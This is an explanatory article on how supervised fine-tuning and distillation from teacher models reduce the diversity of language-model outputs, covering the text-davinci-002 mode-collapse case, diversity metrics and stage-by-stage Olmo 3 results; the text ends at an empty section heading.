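# Supervised fine-tuning and teacher distillation as causes of narrower language model outputs

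## How models are fine-tuned on example answers, and what narrowing means

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce example answers to prompts. It is usually the first step in turning a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. Assistants follow instructions better than base models do, but their answers vary less. Repeated samples for one prompt tend to open the same way and reach the same conclusion. Narrowing means a measured loss of output diversity relative to an earlier version of the model. Researchers disagree about how much of it SFT causes and how much comes from later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which push the model toward outputs that people or automatic checks judge better.

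### The case of text-davinci-002

For a while people mostly blamed RLHF for narrower outputs, partly because of one misidentified model. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), a researcher who writes as Janus documented the oddly uniform outputs of text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to developers. Given the prompt "Are bugs real?", the model returned very similar replies saying that the question has no one answer. Its confidence was extremely high on most tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time), often above 99%. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When the prompt presented the number as the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest face.

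The effect depended on the prompt. Questions and instructions, which probably resemble the model's fine-tuning data, were very likely to trigger it. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced more evenly distributed random numbers than davinci did.

The post's original title blamed all this on RLHF, but Janus later withdrew the claim. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and apologised for spreading the assumption through months of conversations in which nobody objected. The model's behaviour had made the assumption more convincing, since it makes sense that reinforcement learning would reduce variety. So had OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), which presented RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and mentioned only in a footnote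 that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different" method.

OpenAI then published an index of its models that named the method FeedME, for "feedback made easy". *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) restates the index's description of FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The index also showed that text-davinci-002 descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so davinci was not quite the right comparison. This matters little for the random numbers, because Janus had found the two base models' predictions very similar.

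OpenAI's next model, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF, so researchers at Conjecture could make a rough comparison, which they published in 2023 as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. On the first two prompts they tried, the supervised model looked like the collapsed one. They suggested that this is because RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually does not.

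Across four random-number prompts, they did not find that the base model was consistently the most varied. Their figures were also very uncertain because OpenAI's interface did not return probabilities for every token. One of Janus's other examples, a story whose narrator kept walking out, turned up in davinci as well, which suggests that the original post had read too much into it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which came out after they had written their post, showed an RLHF model with lower-entropy, less calibrated predictions than its predecessor. A commenter who had written a great deal of poetry with these models objected that text-davinci-003 was plainly the narrower of the two in use, and that measuring variety in the next token might miss what readers notice over a whole poem. The comparison supports only the claim that, on some prompts, a model that OpenAI had only fine-tuned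 on examples was narrower than one that had been through RLHF.

Two explanations for text-davinci-002's narrow outputs remained open. Imitation training may narrow a model regardless of what it imitates. Or the samples rated 7 out of 7 may have come from models that were already narrow, in which case SFT copied their uniformity. Asked where those samples came from, Jan Leike of OpenAI described a mix of previously trained models, with "probably very few samples from base models if any", but did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. The Conjecture researchers thought the copying explanation unlikely because text-davinci-003 showed that RLHF models need not be collapsed. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so it cannot have supplied the training samples. A participant in the discussion of Janus's correction pointed out that settling the matter would take several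 models, trained by different methods on data whose origin is known.

Forgetting is a third possible cause. A model trained for a long time on a small set of tasks can lose some of what it learned from its much larger original corpus, including rarer ways of answering. OpenAI saw a related problem in its InstructGPT work, where training only on customers' tasks could lower performance on academic language tests. Mixing a little of the original training text back in reduced the drop.

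### One next word, worked through

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit:" and the vocabulary has only four words. The probabilities below are invented and rounded.

| Next word | Base model | Base model at temperature 2 | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model at temperature 2 |
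|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 50% | 37% | 97% | 77% |
| banana | 25% | 26% | 1% | 8% |
| cherry | 12.5% | 18% | 1% | 8% |
| brick | 12.5% | 18% | 1% | 8% |

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the negative sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, H = −Σ p log p. A model certain of one word would have an entropy of zero. With base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits, the base model's entropy here is 1.75 bits and the fine-tuned model's is about 0.24 bits. This change is an example of sharpening, the concentration of probability on outputs that were already the most likely or have become so. Part of the lost entropy came from an error (brick) and part from valid answers (banana and cherry), and the entropy figure does not distinguish them.

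To produce the fine-tuned model, a developer pairs the prompt with an example answer, called the reference response, which here is "apple". The standard SFT objective, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reference response. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss, from 1 bit (−log₂ 0.5) in the base model to about 0.04 bits in the fine-tuned model. For a longer answer, the loss is the sum of the same quantity over every token of the reference, with each token's probability calculated given the reference tokens before it. For this one example, the loss depends only on the probability of "apple", so it does not distinguish "banana", which is also a good answer, from a bad answer such as "brick".

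Temperature is a setting that users can change after training. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. Raising the temperature does not simply undo fine-tuning, as the last column of the table shows. A temperature of 2 makes the fine-tuned model more varied, but banana, cherry and brick rise together because the model no longer gives the fruits higher probabilities than brick. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus also tried raising the temperature of text-davinci-002. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference to the answers about bugs. At 1.9, the answers stayed close to the familiar template until a nonsense token appeared, and then quickly became incoherent.

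KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a target distribution P and a model Q, the forward divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), averages over what the target produces, while the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages over what the model produces. Forward KL therefore heavily penalizes a model for missing answers that the target gives, and reverse KL for giving answers that the target rarely would. Suppose the target is the base model, which produces "apple" half the time, and the tuned model always produces "apple". The forward divergence is infinite because the tuned model never produces the target's other words. The reverse divergence is exactly 1 bit because the tuned model's only answer has probability 1/2 under the target.

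Cross-entropy averaged over a large dataset equals the entropy of the data plus the forward KL from the data to the model. If the dataset contained a thousand people's answers to the fruit prompt and a quarter of them were "banana", the model with the lowest loss would output "banana" a quarter of the time. Training on example answers therefore need not narrow a model's outputs if the dataset includes the variety in people's answers, but most SFT datasets pair each prompt with a single answer.

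The distinction also weakens Conjecture's argument from the RLHF penalty. That penalty is normally a reverse KL, with the model in training as Q and the starting model as P. In the fruit example, a complete collapse onto "apple" would add a penalty of only 1 bit, which a modest gain in reward could outweigh. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* includes a sketch showing that a small divergence limits the change in entropy, but does not claim that the limit is tight.

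### Training stages, teachers and students

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, as in a list of exam problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it a response format. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* illustrates the result with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Tülu 3, an open assistant model, writes a full answer about George W. Bush, including that he served two terms, rather than completing the sentence with a name.

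The training steps after SFT have changed several times. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, set the early pattern. Labellers wrote demonstrations for SFT and also compared model outputs. A reward model learned from these comparisons to predict which output people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then raised the language model's score under that reward model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the later changes. By 2024 open recipes typically ran SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning became the main step. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and then merge their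 skills into one general model.

That merging is a form of distillation, in which a student model trains on targets that a teacher model supplies. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them with SFT. *Efficient Multitask Learning in Small Language Models Through Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama, which developers fine-tuned on outputs of GPT-3.5. In the 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe, the student instead writes its own answers, and training reduces the reverse KL to the relevant teacher's distribution at each token.

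An aligned teacher is one that has itself been through instruction, preference or reward training. If Leike's recollection is right, text-davinci-002 learned partly from such teachers. According to the copying explanation, teachers pass on their own narrowness. Modern SFT data raise the same issue on a larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 at every stage of training, so outputs can be compared between stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the SFT set for its reasoning version, Think, contains about 2.3 million worked solutions, all from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Think lost most of its variety in meaning at SFT, before any preference or reward training.

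Comparing a finished assistant with its base model shows the combined effect of every training stage in between. The effect of SFT can be isolated only with a checkpoint saved straight after it, and even then the reference responses may reflect another model's reward training.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Suppose a model always answers "apple" when someone asks for a fruit, "Lisbon" for a city and "copper" for a metal. Its per-prompt diversity, which is how much repeated samples for the same prompt differ, is zero, while its across-prompt diversity, which is how much answers to different prompts differ, is as high as the questions allow. A user who asks each question once would not notice the lack of variety, but a user who asks for a fruit in ten separate conversations would get "apple" every time.

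The opposite pattern also occurs, where answers to the same prompt vary but answers to different prompts are alike. The discussion of Conjecture's comparison mentioned an over-trained model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Two stories from one prompt could reach the wedding through different events and differ in nearly every sentence. The sameness is clearest when comparing stories from unrelated prompts. Text-davinci-002 showed both patterns to some degree, with near-identical samples for a single question and one evasive template for many similar questions.

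Per-prompt diversity matters most to developers who sample many answers and keep the best. They usually measure success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose two models have the same single-attempt accuracy of 50%. One has an even chance of being right on each attempt at every problem, independently of its other attempts, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The other always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on half the problems, so its pass@10 is still 50%. In practice, pass@k can be much higher than single-attempt accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems at the first attempt and at least 94% within sixteen. Majority voting over several answers also depends on variety, because it can't correct a mistake that every answer repeats.

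Users notice the loss of variety when they want options, such as ten names for a shop or several positions on a contested question. For a factual question, most would prefer reliability to variety, so narrowing is not always a defect. Narrowing also matters for later training. Reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, in which developers sample several answers and train on those that pass a check, both work by favouring some of a model's answers over others, which is impossible if SFT has left the model with only one answer per prompt.

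## How to measure whether fine-tuning has narrowed a model

To measure narrowing, an evaluator gives the same prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning, samples k answers per prompt from each version with fixed sampling settings, and uses several measures to compare how varied the answers are. A careless choice of checkpoints, prompts, sampling settings, k or measures can hide real narrowing or create the appearance of it.

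### Choosing the checkpoints

The comparison needs a true base model and a checkpoint saved straight after SFT of that model. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six general-purpose models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and measured how much the wording of each model's stories overlapped. Overlap roughly doubled or more in five models. In Qwen-3-8B it fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, which would suggest that SFT made the model more varied. But Qwen-3-8B had already been through post-training. Even without chat formatting it kept attempting step-by-step reasoning, and its starting overlap was about twice that of the others. Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that such comparisons should start from models that have completed only pretraining. The Qwen3 family includes both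 Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B, so it is important to check the exact release name.

Pretraining text can contain instruction data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch, and 9.6% of their data mixture came from a source labelled Tulu_Flan. Flan is a collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers. A comparison that starts from such a model still measures what the later SFT stage added, but it may understate the total effect of instruction data. A quick test is to give the supposed base model a question with no other text, many times. If it consistently replies in the style of an assistant, it was probably trained on a good deal of instruction data.

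### Choosing the prompts and presenting them to a base model

The test prompts should include some that invite many different answers and some whose answers a program can check. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts of the first kind. The researchers wrote 100 that ask for random choices, loosely specified facts (such as a capital city in Africa), creative writing or opinions, and added 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They also collected eight human answers to each of the 100 prompts, so evaluators can compare the variety of a model's answers with that of people's. All eight people worked or studied at the same institution, so the researchers treat the variety in their answers as an approximate lower bound on human variety.

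With checkable prompts, such as mathematics problems, an evaluator can measure diversity among correct answers alone to see whether the answers that disappeared were wrong. The test prompts should not appear in the fine-tuning data. When Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for 13-token sequences from their 15 test tasks, they found overlaps of 7% to 30% for six of them. The diversity results on those six followed the same pattern as on the others.

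Base models are also hard to compare with assistants because they have not learned to use a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply. Springer and colleagues asked the assistants for a story beginning "Once upon a time", and gave the base models those four words to continue. This gets a story out of a base model, but the two models receive different inputs. Many base-model outputs are still poor or off topic, and off-topic answers generally raise diversity scores.

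The chat template may also reduce diversity by itself, and Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025), by Yun and colleagues, as evidence that templates do this. If so, comparing an assistant that uses a template to a base model that doesn't mixes the template's effect with that of the new weights. Running the fine-tuned checkpoint with and without its template gives some idea of how much each contributes.

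### Fixing the sampling settings and drawing the answers

Besides temperature, most samplers have a setting called top-p. The sampler keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. In the fruit example, a top-p of 0.95 keeps all four of the base model's words but only "apple" from the fine-tuned model, which gave that word 97%. This reduces the fine-tuned model's entropy to zero and leaves the base model's unchanged, so using the same settings for both models can still exaggerate the difference between them.

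Sampling at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off is the natural way to find out what fine-tuning changed, because it draws from the distribution that training produced. Zhang and colleagues call temperature 1 the best case for diversity, since most commercial interfaces default to lower temperatures or a top-p cut-off. An evaluator who wants to know what users will see should instead sample with the settings those users will have.

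Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0. To test the effect, they also sampled the base model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7. Its answers were 11% less diverse in meaning at the original settings than at the new ones, a small difference beside the 62% drop they report after SFT in the Think version. However, they changed both settings at once, in directions that partly cancel out, and tested only the base model, while the fruit example suggests that a top-p cut-off matters most for a fine-tuned one. Springer and colleagues ran a more informative test. They sampled at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1 and plotted diversity against judged quality, which shows how much variety a higher temperature can recover and how much quality it loses.

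Each answer should come from a fresh conversation. Asking for another answer while the earlier ones are still in view tests a different ability, which is whether the model can vary its answers on request. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues drew ten per prompt. The two models being compared should give the same number of answers per prompt, because that number caps several measures, including the count of distinct answers.

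Kirk and colleagues also showed how to use any diversity measure D to calculate both per-prompt and across-prompt diversity. For per-prompt diversity, they compute D on the k answers to each prompt and average over the N prompts, (1/N) Σ D(Oᵢ), where Oᵢ is the set of answers to prompt i. For across-prompt diversity, they take one answer to each prompt and compute D on the set of N answers.

### Measures of wording

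Token entropy can be measured without comparing answers. The evaluator samples an answer, computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, and averages over the positions. This requires the model's full probabilities, which some commercial interfaces do not return. The average also does not distinguish choices of wording from choices of content. Suppose a model's first token picks one of 16 equally likely settings for a story, and the other 399 tokens follow with certainty. Its average entropy is 4 bits divided by 400 positions, or 0.01 bits, although it can tell 16 different stories. A model that always tells the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every position would average 1 bit.

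Klypa and Cherednichenko measured overlap with Self-BLEU. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many of a text's words and short phrases also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt and averages the results, so a high score means low diversity. The score tends to rise with k because each answer has more texts to match.

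Other measures count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Dividing the number of different n-grams by the total number penalises long answers, because words recur as a text goes on. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is a normalised version that tries to correct for this. If the answers contain T n-grams, of which U are different, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

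EAD = U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T]).

The denominator of EAD is the average number of different tokens in T random draws when every token is equally likely. Kirk and colleagues average EAD over n from 1 to 5. The correction is only partial, because real text repeats common words far more often than random draws do. For 10,000 n-grams and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the denominator is about 9,500, so EAD is only about 5% higher than the plain ratio.

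### Measures of meaning

A sentence-embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance, often labelled SBERT after a family of embedding models, is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers:

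D = 1 − [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a measure of how many different answers a set effectively contains. For k answers, the evaluator puts the similarities between all pairs into a k × k matrix, divides the matrix by k, and finds its eigenvalues λ, which sum to one. The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). It is 1 when the answers are all identical and k when they are all completely dissimilar.

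Suppose a model gives four answers, three identical and one unrelated. Of the six pairs, three have a distance of 0 and three a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 0.5. The similarity matrix divided by 4 has eigenvalues of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the two nonzero values are the shares of the two different answers. The entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or about 0.56, and the Vendi score is e^0.56, or about 1.75. The score is below 2 because one answer is much more common than the other.

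| Four answers | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Two unrelated pairs of identical answers | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every pair half similar (cosine 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.93 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

A mean distance of 0.5 between answers can describe a model that usually gives the same answer or one whose answers all differ moderately. The mean also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. When a large sample is split evenly among m unrelated answers, the mean is about 1 − 1/m, so going from four answers to eight raises it only from 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles.

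Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in practice in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying the number of categories, how evenly items were spread among them, and how different the categories were. They advise against mean pairwise distance. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a graph and measures its structure, was the best single measure, followed by the Vendi score. Their text tests used single sentences from Wikipedia, so the ranking may not hold for sixteen long answers to one prompt.

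The results also depend on the embedding model. When Su and colleagues changed the model, mean pairwise distance improved from weak to reasonable at detecting how evenly sentences were spread across topics. An embedding model built to capture style could not detect differences in meaning. The Vendi score usually relies on the same embeddings as the mean distance, so Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. For code, they also compared the syntax trees of programs, because sentence embeddings may miss differences in how programs work.

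Embeddings can also place two answers close together when they discuss the same subject but take opposite sides. Natural language inference (NLI) models can help because they estimate whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, the evaluator subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment and averages the result over both orders. NLI diversity is one minus the mean of these values over all pairs. A score near 0 means the answers entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and anything higher means contradictions outweigh entailments. The measure cannot distinguish a range of opinions from incoherence, since either can produce a high score. Results also depend on how the evaluator splits long answers into sentences for comparison. Kirk and colleagues sampled sentences from each answer, while Karouzos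 and colleagues compared sentences at the same position, so one extra opening sentence could misalign everything after it.

### Labelling and counting answers

Springer and colleagues had a language model label each story with one word for each of eight attributes: summary, main character, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, worldbuilding and imagery. They computed the entropy of the labels for each attribute and averaged the eight results to get the semantic entropy. The separate entropies show which attributes narrowed. For example, a model might keep varying its locations while giving every main character the same name. But the result depends on the labelling model, which may treat "forest" and "woods" as different places. It also depends on the number of samples, since n stories cannot give an entropy above log n.

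Zhang and colleagues count distinct answers directly. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. With only 100 test pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. To score a model, they use the classifier to compare each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group where the classifier finds a match, or starts a new group if there is none. Distinct-k is the number of groups after k answers. The classifier's mistakes can add up over a series of comparisons.

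These two measures can give different results for the same stories. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one answer under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but the different names raise the entropy that Springer and colleagues measure. Both definitions are valid, so an evaluator should decide in advance which differences matter for the intended use.

Checkable tasks also need a different classifier from the NoveltyBench one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes one trained on solutions from eight models.

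None of the measures so far accounts for answer quality, so an evaluator also needs a quality score. Zhang and colleagues combine the two in a measure called utility. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, repeated answers score zero, and each later answer carries 80% of the weight of the one before, on the assumption that users gradually stop asking for more. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores about 2.2 out of 10. A model that gives many different bad answers also scores poorly. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, the most of any model they tested, but its utility was 2.81.

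### When wording and meaning disagree

A model that paraphrases the same answer, as in "Lisbon is the capital" and "Portugal's seat of government is Lisbon", scores well for varied wording but poorly for varied meaning. The scores are reversed for "My favourite fruit is the apple" and "My favourite fruit is the banana", which give different answers in nearly the same words.

Karouzos and colleagues found that on story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.73 after SFT in the Think version, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.24. They conclude that the trained models express the same content in more varied words. Part of the rise in EAD could instead come from the base model repeating itself. EAD pools the n-grams from all the answers, so a model that gets stuck repeating a sentence scores low even if its stories differ from one another. Checking for repetition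 within single answers would help separate the two explanations.

Researchers also disagree about how much to trust the automatic measures. Kirk and colleagues justify their use of distinct n-grams, embeddings and NLI by citing a 2021 study by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant, which they say found that all three align well with human judgements. Zhang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that existing measures often correlate poorly with human judgements of diversity in content. A sample of the answers is therefore worth reading, especially when the measures give conflicting results.

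### Answer length and hidden reasoning

Fine-tuning often changes how long answers are, which can affect every measure. Longer answers have more room to differ in detail, but they also repeat more common words. Many embedding models ignore text beyond a fixed length, so the score for a long story may reflect only its opening. Karouzos and colleagues checked for a length effect by comparing tasks. Answers to grade-school mathematics problems and to questions about common misconceptions had nearly the same average length, 137 and 142 words, but mean distances of 0.13 and 0.26. Length therefore does not explain the differences between tasks, but it could still affect a comparison between two checkpoints whose answers to the same prompt differ in length. Cutting both models' answers to the same number of tokens and measuring again would test that more directly.

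With reasoning models, the evaluator also has to decide which text to measure. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. A model that reached one answer through many lines of reasoning would look narrow in their results.

### What to report

A careful report includes the exact checkpoints and any instruction data the base model had already seen. It lists the prompts, the template or opening text used for each model, the temperature, top-p, length limit and k, and whether the figures are per-prompt or across-prompt. It also lists the embedding model, classifier or judge used for each score. It should include at least one measure of wording and one of meaning alongside a quality score, with separate results for each task and uncertainty estimated by resampling the prompts.

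A headline figure is easy to misread without the metric, tasks and sampling settings behind it. Karouzos and colleagues report a 62% loss of diversity for Think after SFT. That figure is the drop in mean embedding distance between final answers to the same prompt, averaged over 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. On the story prompts, EAD more than tripled between the same two checkpoints.

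## What supervised-only checkpoints show beside base models and later stages

A checkpoint saved right after SFT can be compared with both the base model and the finished assistant. The best-known early study compared SFT checkpoints only with finished assistants, so it could not show whether SFT narrows a model's outputs.

### Early work, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries for RLHF. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, although NLI diversity hardly differed. The gap between the two models was much smaller across summaries of different posts.

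Kirk and colleagues' main charts compare SFT, RLHF and a method that picks the best of 16 SFT samples. The charts omit the untuned LLaMA, so they show that RLHF narrowed the SFT model's outputs, but not how far SFT had already narrowed the base model's. The SFT model's 16 summaries of a single post scored about as high on distinct n-grams as its summaries of different posts, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that it was already close to the maximum score. This is indirect evidence that SFT on summaries by many different people left plenty of variety in wording, at least at temperature 1.

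They also ran initial tests on instruction-following models and found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, failed on longer answers. Another possible explanation, which nobody tested, is that the SFT model copied some narrowness from its training data before its own reward training began. The answers in that data came from text-davinci-003, which had itself been through RLHF.

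Kirk and colleagues also strengthened the RLHF penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which was the more varied SFT model. Per-prompt diversity fell further, whereas Conjecture had suggested that the penalty protects variety.

*Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models* (2024), by O'Mahony and colleagues, found that SFT and reward training affect variety in the next token differently from variety in whole outputs. Later researchers have cited it as evidence about both stages. Klypa and Cherednichenko cite it as earlier evidence that fine-tuning reduces variety, mostly in small models from the Pythia family, while Karouzos and colleagues list it among the studies that attribute the loss of variety in creative tasks to reward training. The two readings are compatible because token entropy and the variety of whole outputs do not always fall together.

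### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed current evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in April 2026. One is the base model. Three belong to Think, the reasoning line, and three to Instruct, a general-purpose line that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, with a checkpoint after each stage. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

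The 15 tasks cover summarisation, code, mathematics and common misconceptions, along with five free-form tasks: stories, contested questions, real user requests and two sets of general instructions. Most tasks have 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's. The rows for task groups are averages of the paper's per-task figures.

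| Line and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Think, five free-form tasks | −57 | −5 | +5 | 43% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, five free-form tasks | −55 | −8 | −2 | 35% |
| Instruct, other ten tasks | −29 | −31 | −6 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |

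The figure of −38 for Instruct is the change from the base model after two rounds of SFT, so it doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning the base model directly on a more varied dataset. The first round produced the Think SFT checkpoint, which had lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The second, on different data, raised average diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues put the median recovery at 40% of what the model had lost.

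Instruct's recovery varied widely between tasks. On algebra, geometry, common misconceptions and predicting the output of programs, it came back to within about 10% of the base model. On the five free-form tasks it barely recovered, going from 57% below the base model to 55% below. It became narrower on real user requests and on instructions with checkable format rules. According to the paper's text, Think lost more than Instruct at SFT on all 15 tasks, but the paper's per-task figures show that Instruct lost more on these two.

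Not all of the regained variety was useful. First-attempt accuracy on algebra fell from 76% to 56% between the two SFT checkpoints. On one set of news articles, an AI judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 97% of the time, but Instruct's only 20% of the time. On Reddit posts, however, variety and judged quality rose together.

Karouzos and colleagues think the recovery probably happened because Instruct's roughly 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, while Think's came from two teachers. But the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling external tools. The team had no model trained on the Instruct data directly from the base, so they cannot separate the effect of more sources from the effects of these other changes or of retraining a model that had already collapsed. They acknowledge the retraining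 problem.

#### What the later stages removed

Instruct lost 23 points of diversity during DPO, and Think lost only 4. Each stage can only remove diversity that earlier stages left. Think entered DPO with 38% of the base model's diversity and lost about a tenth of it, while Instruct entered with 62% and lost more than a third. The preference data also differed somewhat between the lines, but Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the state SFT had left each model in. A figure such as Think's 4-point loss therefore describes one training sequence rather than DPO in general.

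DPO's effect on Instruct was also concentrated in the tasks where the second round of SFT had restored variety. It removed 63 points on predicting program outputs, 53 on one set of news summaries and 48 on common misconceptions, but only 9 on stories and 2 on real user requests. These results suggest that most of the loss on stories and opinions had already happened by the end of SFT in both lines, while DPO was at least as important as SFT for summaries in Instruct.

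On average, reinforcement learning slightly widened the range of Think's answers and slightly narrowed Instruct's. Instruct's loss was much larger on grade-school mathematics, where DPO had restored 21 points of diversity and reinforcement learning then removed 37. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers made the model rely more on its dominant way of solving the problems.

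The two lines finished at similar levels, 38% and 34%. The researchers infer that the data determine when and how suddenly a model loses variety, but not its final level. The evidence is weak because both lines passed through the same collapsed SFT checkpoint.

#### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but most of them also improved much less. On grade-school mathematics, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think. On stories, an AI judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time, while it preferred Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time. Much of the diversity may have remained because training changed the models so little, so the result may not show that developers can avoid narrowing by skipping SFT.

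One RL-Zero model is harder to explain this way. After longer training on code, its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers were still slightly more varied than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), although about a third of them were wrong. Large gains in accuracy therefore do not always reduce the overall variety of a model's answers. Reinforcement learning can still have drawbacks that do not show up in 16 samples. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that base models overtake models trained with checkable rewards when both get very many attempts.

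#### Turning the reasoning off

The Think model writes out its reasoning before answering, and this format could have narrowed its answers. To check, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer at once. On most tasks the final answers did not become more varied, while accuracy fell, by 18 points on grade-school mathematics and 32 on geometry. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning does not recover diversity on any task.

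Their figures for summaries contradict the second part of that conclusion. When reasoning was turned off, the embedding distance between the Think SFT checkpoint's summaries rose from 0.17 to 0.29 on Reddit posts and from 0.08 to 0.25 on one set of news articles, close to the base model's 0.28. The AI judge rated these summaries much lower, so some of the extra variety probably came from poor summarising. The conclusion holds up better for stories, mathematics and contested questions.

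### One dataset, six models

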